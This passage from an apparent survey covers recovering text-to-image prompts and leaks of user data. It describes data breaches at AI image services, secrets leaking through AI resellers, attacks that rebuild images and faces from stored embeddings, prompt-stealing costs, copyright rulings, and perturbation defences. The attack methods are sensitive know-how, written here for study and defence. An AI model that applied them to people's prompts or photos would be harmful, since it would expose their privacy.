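Details that the generator added, like the green of Williams and colleagues' goblin, can also mislead readers about the prompt's writer. If someone asks for "a nurse" and the generator draws a young blonde woman, a reader of the recovered prompt could mistake "young blonde woman" for the writer's preference. Recovery loses less of a short prompt, since short prompts often name only the subject. In DiffusionDB, the most common prompt length is about 6 to 12 tokens, far below the average of about 60 on Lexica.

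### Prompts in files and public galleries

An image file can contain the prompt used to generate it. For example, AUTOMATIC1111 and ComfyUI by default write the prompt, seed and settings into the PNG files they save so that users can reproduce a result. Anyone who receives the original file can read the exact wording with a free program.

News agencies and photographers use a metadata standard maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). Version 2025.1, published in November 2025, has fields called "AI Prompt Information" and "AI Prompt Writer Name". According to IPTC, the popular metadata program ExifTool already supports both. A file with both fields filled in connects a prompt to a named person, which inversion cannot do. The stored text may still differ from what the person typed. In *Video Metadata Hub v1.7 released*, which covers the same field for video,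 IPTC explains that creators can use it to describe how they prompted the system, and that the text may not reproduce the file.

Public galleries such as Lexica show prompts without the image file, and *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023) uses prompts scraped from Midjourney's Discord server. The Stable Diffusion server's terms put users' prompts and images in the public domain, so its users had formally agreed to this kind of collection. Wang and colleagues offer a form for removing entries from DiffusionDB, but it cannot remove copies that others have already downloaded.

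### Leaks from image services

Private services also leak prompts. Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether a breach exposed their email address, describes four cases in *Muah.AI Data Breach*, *KomikoAI Data Breach* (2026), *Cuties AI Data Breach* (2026) and *My Lovely AI Data Breach* (2026). For My Lovely AI, Help Net Security's *113,000 explicit prompts from AI girlfriend platform exposed* (2026) gives the number of prompts with user IDs attached. Two other services left their data accessible without a password. The AI Incident Database has an account of the GenNomis leak by the person who found the files, and Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server* covers ImagineArt.

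| Service | What leaked | Link to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Muah.AI, September 2024 | Image prompts, 1.9 million email addresses | Addresses leaked alongside the prompts |
| KomikoAI, February 2026 | Prompts, names, posts, about 1 million email addresses | Readers can match individual prompts to addresses |
| Cuties AI, listed March 2026 | Prompts for adult images, links to the images, 144,000 email addresses | Data include the account behind each image and a stated preference for "female" or "trans" |
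| My Lovely AI, April 2026 | About 113,000 explicit prompts, 106,000 email addresses | Nearly 70,000 prompts have a user ID |
| GenNomis | Prompts with links to their images | The finder saw no user data in a limited sample |
| ImagineArt and two chat apps | 116 GB of live logs, including prompts | Logs include tokens that keep users logged in |

These leaks are the best evidence that image prompts reveal sexuality, since many of the Muah.AI prompts were highly sexual and many described child exploitation. Help Net Security warns that people in the My Lovely AI data could face sextortion (blackmail with sexual material). Inverting an image takes seconds to hours and returns an approximate prompt, whereas one stolen database contains a hundred thousand exact prompts, often with their writers' addresses.

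Image apps also store the photographs that users upload for editing. PetaPixel's *AI Image App Leaks 1.5 Million User-Generated Photos* (2026) describes an Android app that left more than 1.5 million uploaded photos and 385,000 uploaded videos in an open storage folder. Poor security seems common among such apps. OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) reports that 196 of 198 tested iPhone apps, most of them AI apps, had leaked user data, though such a high rate suggests the researchers probably did not pick the apps at random. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (October 2026) reports that the AI service 302.ai exposed over 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, though the investigators did not confirm any malicious access.

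### Logs at providers and resellers

A prompt may pass through several companies before it reaches the model. HD Moore, a researcher at the security firm Dragos, tested what happens on the way by sending nearly two million requests to AI services between July and November 2026. Each contained fake secrets, such as a cloud password or a private web address. Moore sent each secret only once, to one provider, so if somebody used it later, the team knew which route had leaked it.

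The team found signs of break-ins at three or more hosting providers. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, thieves took about 200 fake Amazon cloud keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts through ordinary logging functions. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that systems at one Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret addresses in over half of the requests sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds among requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", so the privacy settings gave no visible protection there. According to Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*, someone in China opened one address 24 days after the request. The article also notes that the study does not show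 that every provider leaks.

The method probably misses most people who read prompts. A thief can be detected when they try a stolen password, but someone who reads "my sister Anna Keller in a hospital bed" in a log leaves no comparable sign.

### What stored embeddings reveal

Many services store embeddings, for instance to search a photo library, and some apps send a server an image's CLIP features instead of the image. In *TrustCLIP*, Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the image an attacker could rebuild from such features. They assumed the attacker obtains a sequence of vectors for the image, which holds more detail than the single vector CLIP compares with text. The attack uses IP-Adapter, a small network that feeds CLIP's image features into Stable Diffusion.

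The rebuilt pictures of indoor and outdoor scenes had an average DreamSim distance of 0.215 from the original photographs. DreamSim measures how different two images look to people, and identical images score 0. The rebuilt pictures preserved layout, pose, apparent age, skin tone and facial expression, but their pixels matched the originals much less closely, with an SSIM of 0.288 out of 1.

Athanasiou and colleagues describe some rebuilt faces as clearly recognisable, but they judged this by eye. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) measured identity similarity and found only 0.10 to 0.17 between the originals and faces rebuilt from CLIP-type embeddings. Arc2Face, a generator built for faces, scored 0.24 and 0.28 on two face-recognition models when it started from a face-recognition embedding, still well short of a genuine match. Both findings can be true, because a rebuilt picture may show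 a bearded man of the right age in the right clothes, whom a friend might recognise, without showing his actual face.

Attackers can get much more from face-recognition embeddings, which developers train specifically to tell people apart, than from CLIP embeddings. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attack with an average success rate of 85.1 per cent, even when the people in the original photographs wore make-up. A leaked database of face-recognition embeddings is therefore more dangerous, at least for proving who someone is.

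An attacker can also turn an image embedding into text, even without using the encoder that produced it. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Collect public images with captions, split the captions into tags such as "dog" or "beach", and encode the images and tags with a public model.
2. Map the stolen embedding into that model's space.
3. Retrieve the tags closest to it.
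4. Have a language model write a description from the tags.

A prompt recovered from an image describes the picture, with the same gaps as any caption. A stored embedding of the original prompt reveals far more. For example, EDITOR's translator can turn such embeddings back into close versions of ordinary captions. Companies that store text embeddings should therefore protect them as carefully as the prompts.

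### Photographs of people

Prompt inversion also works on ordinary photographs, so it might return the name of the person shown. This can happen only if CLIP learned to connect the face with the name, which requires captioned photographs of that person in its training data. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on about 8,000 photographs of celebrities. Their best model chose the right name 59.2 per cent of the time from a list of 100 names, and 43.3 per cent of the time from a list of 1,000. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues later showed, in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, that such tests can reveal with high accuracy whether a person's photographs were in the training data.

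In both tests, the model chose from a list of names. Prompt inversion is harder because it has to assemble the name from tokens, and neither test measures how often inversion succeeds. Wen and colleagues ran PEZ on celebrity portraits, but they scored the similarity of the generated pictures and did not check the names.

For a private person, a search is more likely to return the name of a celebrity who looks similar. CLIP Interrogator made this error when it returned "looks like alison brie" for a different woman. Lettering in a photograph, such as a name badge or street sign, is a more reliable source of identifying text because a vision-language model can often read it.

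Inversion and the extraction of training images can both expose real people, but they put different people at risk. Inversion starts from a picture and looks for words, so the main risk is to whoever wrote the prompt or appears in the picture. Extraction uses words to make a generator reproduce a picture it memorised during training, so the risk is to the people in the training data. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) reports that generators given generic product descriptions produced near-copies of photographs found on shopping sites. Some showed real people, apparently models. The prompts did not contain the original captions, so an ordinary customer could produce such a copy by accident.

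### Simple protections and their costs

A single ExifTool command can remove a picture's metadata before publication. This also removes the credit and the record of which AI system made the picture, so it makes sense to publish a stripped copy and keep the original. Stripping metadata does not protect against inversion, so some people alter the image itself before publishing it.

Generating pictures locally keeps the prompt away from every provider and reseller. Moore recommends running AI models locally in general, but the user has to pay for the hardware and can't run models whose developers keep them private. Local programs may write the prompt into the image file, so the user still has to remove it.

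Limits on how long a provider keeps data would have greatly reduced some of the leaks. The open folder that PetaPixel describes seems to have held every file uploaded since the app's launch in June 2023, and a 30-day limit would have left only the last month's files. Such limits also delete users' history and evidence that the provider might need to investigate abuse. Customers usually can't check that a provider deletes anything, and Moore's test gives them reason to doubt that it does. Keeping prompts separate from account details also helps, since someone who stole the prompts would not also get their writers' account details.

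Services that filter prompts for secrets look for known password formats. A filter of that kind would miss Anna Keller's name and her illness.

### Encryption and split inference

Encryption in storage and in transit protects a prompt from outsiders, but the generator normally has to decrypt it. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read, and secure multi-party computation divides the work so that no participant sees the whole input. *Public Diffusion Models, Private Images* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work that uses these techniques to hide a prompt during image generation. Both techniques are still much slower than ordinary computing.

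Zhang and colleagues protect images rather than prompts. Anyone who obtains the stored latent of an image can recover the image by running a public copy of the diffusion model. Their method adds noise derived from a secret key at every step from image to latent. Reversing the process with the right key cancels the noise, while any error from a wrong key grows until the result is unrecognisable. The method adds under 5 per cent to the computing time. For a latent that is only being stored, ordinary file encryption gives the same protection and relies on better-tested assumptions.

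In split inference, the user's device runs the first layers of a model and sends the resulting vectors to a server, which runs the rest. This does not hide the prompt by itself, because the vectors still identify its tokens. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, add small networks on the device that compress each vector to between 256 and 1,024 numbers and expand it again. They limit the attacker's chance of recovering the whole prompt with the formula

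P(success) ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ N,

where I is the number of bits that the vectors reveal about the prompt and N is the number of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a ten-token prompt has log₂ N of about 150. If the vectors reveal 74 bits, the attacker succeeds at most half the time.

The limit in this form holds only if all prompts are equally likely, and real prompts are not. If a fifth of users typed "a cat", an attacker who saw no vectors could be right a fifth of the time by always guessing "a cat", although the formula gives 1/150.

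The evidence for the compression itself is stronger. Many defences only add a small, fixed correction to each vector, which an attacker can often undo. If a defence turns every number h into h + 0.5h, for example, dividing by 1.5 restores it. When Noorbakhsh and colleagues tested such defences, the attacker used in training recovered only about 50 per cent of tokens, but a newly trained one recovered over 85 per cent. Compression, which permanently discards information, reduced the recovery of sensitive words such as medical terms by 15 to 35 per cent and added under 9 per cent to the response time.

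These tests used language models, but the idea might also work for newer image generators, which use language models as text encoders. The images would then lose some of what the prompt described, since a server cannot draw a detail that the device has removed from the vectors.

### Features that resist reconstruction

Athanasiou and colleagues protect image features by placing a small network between CLIP and whatever uses its output. Training rewards the network for accurate image recognition and penalizes it when IP-Adapter can rebuild the picture. The table compares this method with random noise that changes the features by the same amount.

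| Features | Scenes recognised correctly | DreamSim distance of rebuilt pictures (higher is more private) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 83.4% | 0.21 |
| CLIP with random noise | 12.5% | 0.64 |
| TrustCLIP | 82.9% | 0.80 |

The trade-off is worse for a model that answers questions about images. The distance rose only from 0.32 to 0.39, while accuracy on a standard question set fell from 79.2 to 76.3 per cent. On another test, scores for counting objects and reading text fell by 14.5 and 12.2 per cent. A stronger version raised the distance to 0.62 but did much worse on several tests.

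The researchers also ran an adaptive attack by retraining IP-Adapter on the protected features. Retraining raised the rebuilt scenes' PSNR, a pixel comparison that is higher for closer copies, only from 10.62 to 11.04, compared with 13.58 without protection. Protection had less effect on a simple non-diffusion decoder, which scored 13.77 on protected features and 14.40 on ordinary ones, though blurry pictures can do well on PSNR.

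Athanasiou and colleagues conclude that TrustCLIP's network removes information, but it does so by adding a correction to the original vectors, the design that Noorbakhsh and colleagues warn against. The corrections are large, so they may not be reversible. However, the tests show only that these attackers failed to extract the missing details, and a better attacker might still find them.

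## Prompts as goods: markets, costs and law

People who sell prompts need to keep them hidden, because buyers are unlikely to pay for text they already have. But sellers have to show pictures made with the prompts to attract buyers, and anyone who sees the pictures can try to recover the prompt.

### How the markets work

On PromptBase, the oldest and best-known prompt marketplace, customers browse sample pictures and buy the prompts that produced the ones they like. Under its *Prompt Submission Guidelines*, PromptBase accepts almost only templates, with the replaceable part in square brackets. For example, a buyer can replace "[KEYWORD]" with "koala" to get a tiny 3D koala icon. PromptBase rejects prompts that a buyer could guess from the title or samples, and listings whose samples are too similar, such as nine hot dogs for a food photography template. The varied samples that help buyers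 judge a template also help template-stealing methods such as EvoStealer.

According to PromptBase, a purchase includes the prompt text, four to nine examples, a guide by the seller, the original pictures, a permanent licence for commercial use, chat support, future updates and a refund if the prompt doesn't work.

Shen and colleagues estimated that PromptBase's top 50 sellers sold about 45,000 prompts in nine months, for $186,525. That is about $4.14 per prompt and $415 per seller per month. In conference slides, Shen (2024) dates the estimate to October 2023 and mentions one seller whose prompts brought in over $18,000. PromptBase takes a 20 per cent commission, or nothing if the buyer comes through the seller's own link, according to *Prombase*, a page on the software review site G2.

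PromptBase had 10,000 registered users in November 2022. By September 2026 it had over 500,000 users and 310,000 prompts, according to *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026). These figures don't include sales, so they don't show whether sellers earn more. *Online Prompt Pricing based on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit and Hierarchical Stackelberg Game* (2024) reported prices from $2.99 to $6.99, and the top price had risen to $29.99 by 2026.

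Many prompts sell rarely or never. In February 2026, PromptBase (2026) announced Select, a subscription for such prompts. Buyers pay $14 to $19 a month for ten downloads, and sellers earn $1 per download. By default, Select includes prompts that are over 60 days old, cost $6.99 or less and have not sold in the past 60 days. A subscriber who uses all ten downloads pays $1.40 to $1.90 per prompt, well below the usual price.

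Deng and colleagues cite an estimate of $222 million for the global prompt engineering market in 2023. That estimate covers software and services, so it is a poor measure of prompt sales. Annualized, the income of PromptBase's top 50 sellers would be about 0.1 per cent of that figure.

### What it costs to copy a prompt

Stealing a prompt saves money only if recovering it costs less than buying it. Deng and colleagues use this to limit the number of trial pictures. They assume an average prompt price of $3.99 and a thief on Midjourney's $30 monthly plan. The plan includes 15 hours of fast generation, enough for 900 requests at one minute each. It also includes unlimited slow generation, which allows another 4,320 requests a month at ten minutes each if a program runs day and night. The total is 5,220 requests for $30, or about $0.006 each. At that price, $3.99 pays for 665 requests.

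The price of $0.006 is realistic only for someone who uses the plan nonstop. With fast requests alone, each costs about 3.3 cents and the limit falls to about 120. Someone who subscribes for a month to copy one prompt pays $30, enough to buy seven prompts. The calculation therefore applies better to a thief who copies prompts in bulk than to someone who wants only one.

The table gives Deng and colleagues' costs, along with image and style similarity on ten marketplace prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

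| Method | Training cost | Cost per prompt | Image similarity | Style similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptStealer | $95 | under $0.01 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | none | $0.04 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| PromptThief | $357 | $0.27 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| CLIP Interrogator | none | $0.49 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| PEZ | none | $6.25 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

The cost figure for PEZ is too high. It appears to consist of 1,000 requests at $0.006 each, plus about $0.25 for 8.3 minutes on a rented graphics card. But PEZ never runs the image generator, so its real cost is closer to $0.25. Even at that price, it is a poor way to steal prompts for resale, because PromptBase would reject its odd tokens as gibberish.

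PromptThief's $0.27 pays for about 45 trial pictures. That figure seems to leave out 3.6 minutes of graphics card time, which would add about $0.11. Training is the larger expense, at $357. If each theft saves $3.72, a thief has to copy about 96 prompts to recover that amount. If the savings are based on Select's price per download instead, the thief has to copy roughly 220 to 320. A thief who gets hold of a trained model avoids this cost, which may be one reason Deng and colleagues share their attack code only with verified researchers.

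GPT-4o needs no preparation and returns a readable description for four cents. For someone who only wants a similar picture, it is probably the best value in the table. PromptThief costs more but matches the style more closely, though ten prompts are too few to measure the difference precisely. A buyer who pays $3.99 gets the exact text, the guide, the licence and the refund guarantee.

Li and colleagues emphasize the harm of resale, since a thief can list a stolen prompt on another marketplace. But a dishonest reseller could buy the prompt once for $3.99 and sell the exact text many times. Inversion saves that person only a few dollars and gives them a worse prompt. Sellers probably face a larger threat from customers who would have paid but instead get a good enough description from a chatbot.

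Sellers of finished images face a similar problem. *Iteratively Prompting Multimodal LLMs to Reproduce Natural and AI-Generated Images* (2024) describes an attack on marketplaces for AI images and on stock photo companies. The attack uses models that accept both text and images to write prompts that produce comparable images at much lower cost.

### How PromptBase and Microsoft responded

Shen and colleagues reported their attack to PromptBase, which acknowledged it and launched a tool for watermarking sample pictures. The announcement, *Watermark Editor* (April 2023), gives Midjourney's /describe command, which suggests prompts for an uploaded image, as an example of what the tool is meant to counter. Sellers can add a faint jigsaw pattern or their own text and choose the watermark's strength. PromptBase called this a "potentially losing arms race" but said it was not worried, because its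 products are templates with guides and support. That is a reasonable defence of the business, although a thief who recovers a template still gets the main part of the product. PromptSea, a smaller marketplace, discusses the risk in its white paper.

Shen and colleagues also say that Microsoft recognized their attack in its vulnerability classification for AI systems, which the company uses to rank reported security flaws. The first version of the classification (Microsoft, 2023) listed two related flaws: extracting another user's input and extracting a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot.

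Microsoft's current classification no longer counts recovering a system prompt as a vulnerability. It still covers extracting or reconstructing other users' inputs, which it rates Important if the data are confidential and Low if they are general or public. Its example is a language model that reveals part of another user's text.

Recovering a prompt from a marketplace picture probably would not qualify. The category covers information that an attacker infers by using the model, whereas PromptStealer works from the finished picture and never queries the generator. The inference must also be accurate enough, and recovered prompts are usually only approximate. Recovering a private user's prompt would fit the category better, but the picture would have to reveal much more than it usually does.

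### Copyright in the prompt and in the picture

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. A seller could therefore have copyright in a prompt only if its wording is original expression. Copyright in the prompt is separate from copyright in the picture, and most rulings so far concern pictures.

In the United States, the Copyright Office's March 2023 registration guidance noted that some prompts may be creative enough for copyright, but that this would not extend to the resulting pictures. The Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (January 2025) states that, for the pictures to be protected, a human must determine enough of the expressive elements, and that "the mere provision of prompts" does not meet this test. Law firm Foley & Lardner's *Clarifying the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works* (2025) reads the report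 as making an exception where the prompt itself involves a copyrightable work. A poem used as a prompt might be an example.

The US Copyright Office gave the example of a prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report*, the prompt did not specify the cat's breed, colouring, pose or expression, or the human hand that appeared in the picture. The Office concluded that the user did not control enough of the result. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. The applicant in that case had named a machine as the sole author, so the ruling doesn't settle what a person's prompt contributes.

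In the European Union, a text has copyright if it is its author's own intellectual creation. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that even an eleven-word extract can meet this standard, so a prompt's short length does not rule out protection. In 2023, a Prague court refused copyright for a DALL·E picture of two people signing a contract. The claimant had not proved that he wrote the prompt, and the court treated a prompt as at most the idea for a picture.

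Chinese courts have disagreed about whether copyright protects AI-generated pictures. The Beijing Internet Court granted protection in one case, giving weight to the plaintiff's detailed choices, including prompts such as "cool pose" and "film grain" (Baker McKenzie, *A landmark court ruling on copyright protection for AI-generated works*, 2024). The Zhangjiagang People's Court refused protection for pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs. The plaintiff in that case had posted the prompt along with the pictures to interest manufacturers (Technology's Legal Edge, *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright*, 2025).

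On 6 November 2025, the Huangpu District People's Court in Shanghai ruled on whether AI prompts qualify as works under copyright law. City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling* quotes a higher Shanghai court as saying that the question had no earlier precedent. The plaintiff had written six Midjourney prompts for illustrations in the style of Alphonse Mucha, with subjects such as a turquoise butterfly and an amethyst tree on papyrus. Another Midjourney account used identical prompts, and the defendants posted nearly identical pictures on social media.

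Barry Sookman's *Copyright in AI Prompts* (2026) sets out the arguments. The plaintiff compared the prompts to film scripts and said that their originality lay in combining Mucha's style with imaginary plants and animals, since Mucha mostly drew young women. The defendants replied that choosing words for a machine is like typing search terms, and that the prompts conveyed ideas.

The court agreed with the defendants, finding that the prompts listed conventional terms without grammatical or logical connections and showed no individual artistic judgement. Shen and colleagues' data give some support to the point about conventional terms, because "alphonse mucha" appears 3,716 times in their Lexica collection and "art nouveau" 1,132 times. The court also rejected effort as a basis for protection, saying that human input must be "creative, not merely laborious". Repeatedly rearranging common style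 words is usually not enough for protection, but a more specific prompt with distinctive creative expression could qualify.

China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026) adds two reasons for caution about the ruling's reach. The plaintiff also failed to prove that the defendants controlled the account that used the prompts, so the claim would have failed anyway. The decision is not one of the cases that China's courts select as guidance, so it may have limited value as precedent.

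The copied prompts in the Shanghai case were identical to the originals, which helped the plaintiff. A prompt recovered by inversion usually has different wording, so even a seller whose prompt has copyright would have to show that the thief copied its expression, and not just the idea visible in the picture.

### Contracts and trade secrets

A contract can protect a prompt even without copyright, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. The *Prompt Licensing Overview* from Photo Booth FX, a company that sells image prompts, allows buyers to make unlimited pictures but not to transfer or sublicense the files. Such terms help against a buyer who resells the prompt, but do little against someone who never agreed to them and recovers it from a sample picture on social media.

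Shen and colleagues report that marketplace terms describe prompts as their sellers' intellectual property, and conclude that stealing prompts violates intellectual property rights. This conclusion is too strong because, although a marketplace can require its users to promise not to copy prompts, its terms cannot create a copyright that the law does not provide.

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It could help a company if an employee leaks its in-house prompts or someone breaks into its server. A prompt on public sale for $3.99 is harder to call secret, unless buyers promise confidentiality. Eden, a marketplace for AI assistants, forbids buyers to share the instructions they buy but tells sellers that it does not promise secrecy.

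Trade secret law also usually allows reverse engineering. The US federal statute does not count it as an improper way to obtain a secret, and the EU directive lets people observe, study and test a publicly available product. Working out a prompt from a published picture seems similar. The seller would have a stronger case if the person who did it had agreed not to or had obtained the picture unlawfully.

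### Legitimate uses of inversion

Li and colleagues list data attribution, provenance and watermark checks as useful applications. Attribution means tracing a picture to the data or artists that influenced it, and provenance means finding out which model made it. An investigator might, for example, recover a prompt, run it through several generators and compare the results with the picture. The comparison could suggest where to look, but a recovered prompt is weak evidence by itself. PromptStealer was trained on prompts full of artists' names, so it could add a name the user never typed, which might lead to a false accusation of copying that artist.

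People more often use prompt recovery to learn how to write prompts, which doesn't require an exact match. PromptBase says that tools like /describe are often inaccurate but give people a good start. A beginner who sees "isometric" or "diffuse lighting" in a recovered prompt learns a term they can use elsewhere. People can also use inversion to reconstruct prompts they have lost.

### Should the law protect prompts?

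Sellers can fairly say that good prompts take skill, time and money. Shen and colleagues mention a software project whose logo designers spent about $30 on DALL·E 2 while trying out prompts. If anyone can take the finished prompt for a few cents, fewer people may develop and test templates for others. Some prompts are also long and carefully written, and there is no obvious reason to treat them differently from other short texts.

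The case against protecting image prompts is that most of them combine stock phrases. The Shanghai court also worried that exclusive rights in short keyword prompts would restrict the free use of language. Many prompts rely on the names of artists who are not paid when the prompts are sold. Letting a seller own "in the style of Mucha" would be odd, since Mucha's copyright would not have covered a style.

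Inversion research adds another reason for doubt, because quite different texts can produce similar pictures. Much of a prompt's commercial value therefore lies in the look it produces rather than its exact wording, so copyright in the wording would miss much of what sellers want to protect. A right broad enough to stop people from describing a picture in their own words would give sellers control over a style. Protection against verbatim copying is easier to defend, at least for elaborate prompts.

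PromptBase uses AI to compare each new submission with the prompts on sale, and bans users who relist someone else's work. This should catch a reseller who copies the text, but a prompt recovered from the pictures may differ enough to pass. The rules also forbid systematic copying of other sellers' ideas, which is harder to detect because PromptBase allows different prompts for similar ideas.

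## Protecting published images against prompt recovery

Sellers who get little help from copyright can still try to make their sample pictures harder for a thief's software to interpret. Most proposals use an adversarial perturbation, a small, hard-to-see change computed to make a model misread the image. Others use a watermark, either visible text or a hidden signal that only a detector program can find. Both look weak in the published tests, mainly because a thief can retrain a model or switch to another one.

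### How a small change can mislead a model

A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. Suppose a classifier multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.0001 or -0.0001 and adds up the results to get its raw score for the modifier "alphonse mucha". A defender who knows the weights can shift every value by 8/255 of its range in the direction that lowers the score. People rarely notice such a small shift, but together the shifts lower the score by 786,432 × 0.0001 × 8/255, or about 2.5. This would reduce a probability of 80 per cent for the modifier to 25 per cent, below PromptStealer's threshold of 60 per cent.

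Random noise of the same size raises the score at about half of the values and lowers it at the others, so the total changes by only about 0.003. A classifier with unrelated weights responds to the defender's shifts much as it does to random noise, which is why a perturbation can fail against a model that the defender did not have. Real networks are more complicated, and perturbations sometimes carry over between similar models.

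### PromptShield

Shen and colleagues designed PromptShield to protect pictures from their own attack, PromptStealer. PromptShield targets the attack's modifier classifier rather than its subject generator, because a thief can correct a wrong subject by looking at the picture, while missing modifiers are hard to spot. It hides only artists' names, which strongly affect a picture's style.

PromptShield takes the original prompt's modifiers, deletes the artists and searches for a perturbation that makes the classifier output the shortened list. It uses I-FGSM, a method that repeats one small step, here 100 times:

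x_next = clip(x - α · sign(∇L(x))).

L measures how far the classifier's output is from the shortened list, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the colour values. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, α sets its size, and the clip function keeps the total change within a fixed limit.

The overlap between the original and recovered artists fell from 0.49 to 0.06. The table shows the other results, including those of an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to overcome it. Here, the attacker retrained the classifier on shielded pictures with their true modifiers.

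| Measure | No defence | PromptShield | PromptShield, retrained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (1 to 5) | 4.45 | 1.85 | 4.05 |
| Image similarity | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Semantic similarity of prompts | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Overlap of all modifiers | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

PromptShield raised the overlap of all modifiers from 0.43 without a defence to 0.74, so the thief recovered more of the prompt's other modifiers. Shen and colleagues suggest that the classifier predicts these modifiers better once the artist information is gone. A simpler explanation is that PromptShield pushes the classifier towards the original list of modifiers with only the artists removed. If a prompt names no artist, that list is complete, and the perturbation can only help the thief. Zhao and colleagues point out that many marketplace prompts name no artist. The problem may depend on the optimisation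 method, because the overlap fell to 0.21 when C&W was used instead. But C&W changed the pictures far more and lowered the human rating only to 2.50.

PromptShield also needs white-box access to the thief's classifier, which a seller would not normally have. Shen and colleagues call this its main weakness. They computed a perturbation against CLIP Interrogator that misled the program into returning phrases such as "m 1 abrams tank" and "brain scan" for a picture of a big cat guarding a temple. The same kind of perturbation gave little protection against PromptStealer.

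After retraining, the semantic similarity of the prompts recovered completely and the human rating mostly recovered, but image similarity rose only from 0.71 to 0.73. The ratings probably come from very few pictures, so it's unclear how fully the attack recovered.

### Perturbing only the valuable modifiers

Deng and colleagues argue that a defence should protect the modifiers that give a prompt its value. They look for modifiers that are both rare, so that a thief can't easily guess them, and influential, so that the picture changes when they are missing. Their procedure discards the most frequent 10 per cent of modifiers in a collection and gives each remaining modifier m the weight

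w(m) = C(m) / (sum of C over all remaining modifiers),

where C(m) is the modifier's contribution to the picture, which they estimate from style similarity. The modifiers with the highest weights get protection. Deng and colleagues report that fewer than 20 tokens account for over 90 per cent of the total contribution.

This rule would discard every modifier that PromptStealer's classifier can output, because those 7,672 modifiers are the most frequent 9.88 per cent in Shen and colleagues' Lexica collection. The classifier could not name the remaining modifiers even without a defence. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that PromptStealer already did badly on valuable modifiers, with a text similarity of 0.16, compared with 0.46 for all modifiers.

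The white-box version of the defence changes the picture to reduce the loss

L = sum of c_k · (-log(1 - p_k)),

where p_k is the classifier's probability for protected modifier k and c_k is that modifier's share of the contribution. A modifier with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 times its share to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.1 times its share. The perturbation therefore concentrates on influential modifiers that the classifier is confident about.

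The black-box version works without access to the thief's model. A diffusion model generates a picture without the protected features. The program then adjusts the seller's picture to bring its compressed representation closer to the generated picture's, while an extra loss term keeps the adjusted picture visually similar to the original.

The white-box perturbation reduced PromptStealer's similarity score on the valuable modifiers from 0.16 to 0.01, but its score over the whole prompt fell only from 0.62 to 0.58. The black-box version left the whole-prompt score at 0.62. Deng and colleagues attribute these results to other modifiers that overlap in meaning with the protected ones. For example, a thief who recovers "art nouveau" and "flowing lines" may not need "alphonse mucha".

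The defence had little effect on PromptThief, Deng and colleagues' own attack. The white-box perturbation lowered its image similarity from 0.89 to 0.86 and its style similarity from 0.63 to 0.61. When they retrained PromptThief on perturbed pictures, image similarity rose to 0.88 and style similarity returned to 0.63. Simply asking GPT-4o to describe the picture also worked almost as well with a defence as without one, with image similarities of 0.73 and 0.74.

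### Detecting a stolen style

Deng and colleagues also propose a watermark for finding copies after a theft. They train a small detector on features from a fixed image encoder to distinguish pictures that show the effect of at least one protected modifier from pictures that show none. They describe this as embedding a signature, but the procedure adds nothing to the picture and uses the visual effect of the seller's own modifiers as the watermark.

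A positive result therefore shows that a picture has the protected look, but not that someone stole the prompt, because another person could have typed the same modifiers independently. Preferring rare modifiers makes such coincidences less likely but can't rule them out.

To limit false accusations, Deng and colleagues estimate the highest plausible false-positive rate with the Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating a proportion from a limited sample. If the detector wrongly flags a share p of the test pictures, the upper limit is

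[p + ρ²/2N + ρ√(p(1 - p)/N + ρ²/4N²)] / (1 + ρ²/N),

where N is the number of test pictures and ρ is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. Suppose the test set has 100 pictures with the protected modifiers and 100 without, and the detector wrongly flags two of those without. Then p is 0.02. Deng and colleagues count both groups in N, which gives an upper limit of 4.4 per cent. But only the 100 pictures without the modifiers can produce a false positive, so N should be 100, and the limit is 5.9 per cent.

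Even a low false-positive rate is a problem when a marketplace scans many pictures. PromptBase's 310,000 prompts, with at least four samples each, would come to over 1.2 million pictures. At a rate of 2 per cent, a detector would wrongly flag about 25,000 of them. A match could justify comparing the two prompts more closely, but it would be weak evidence by itself.

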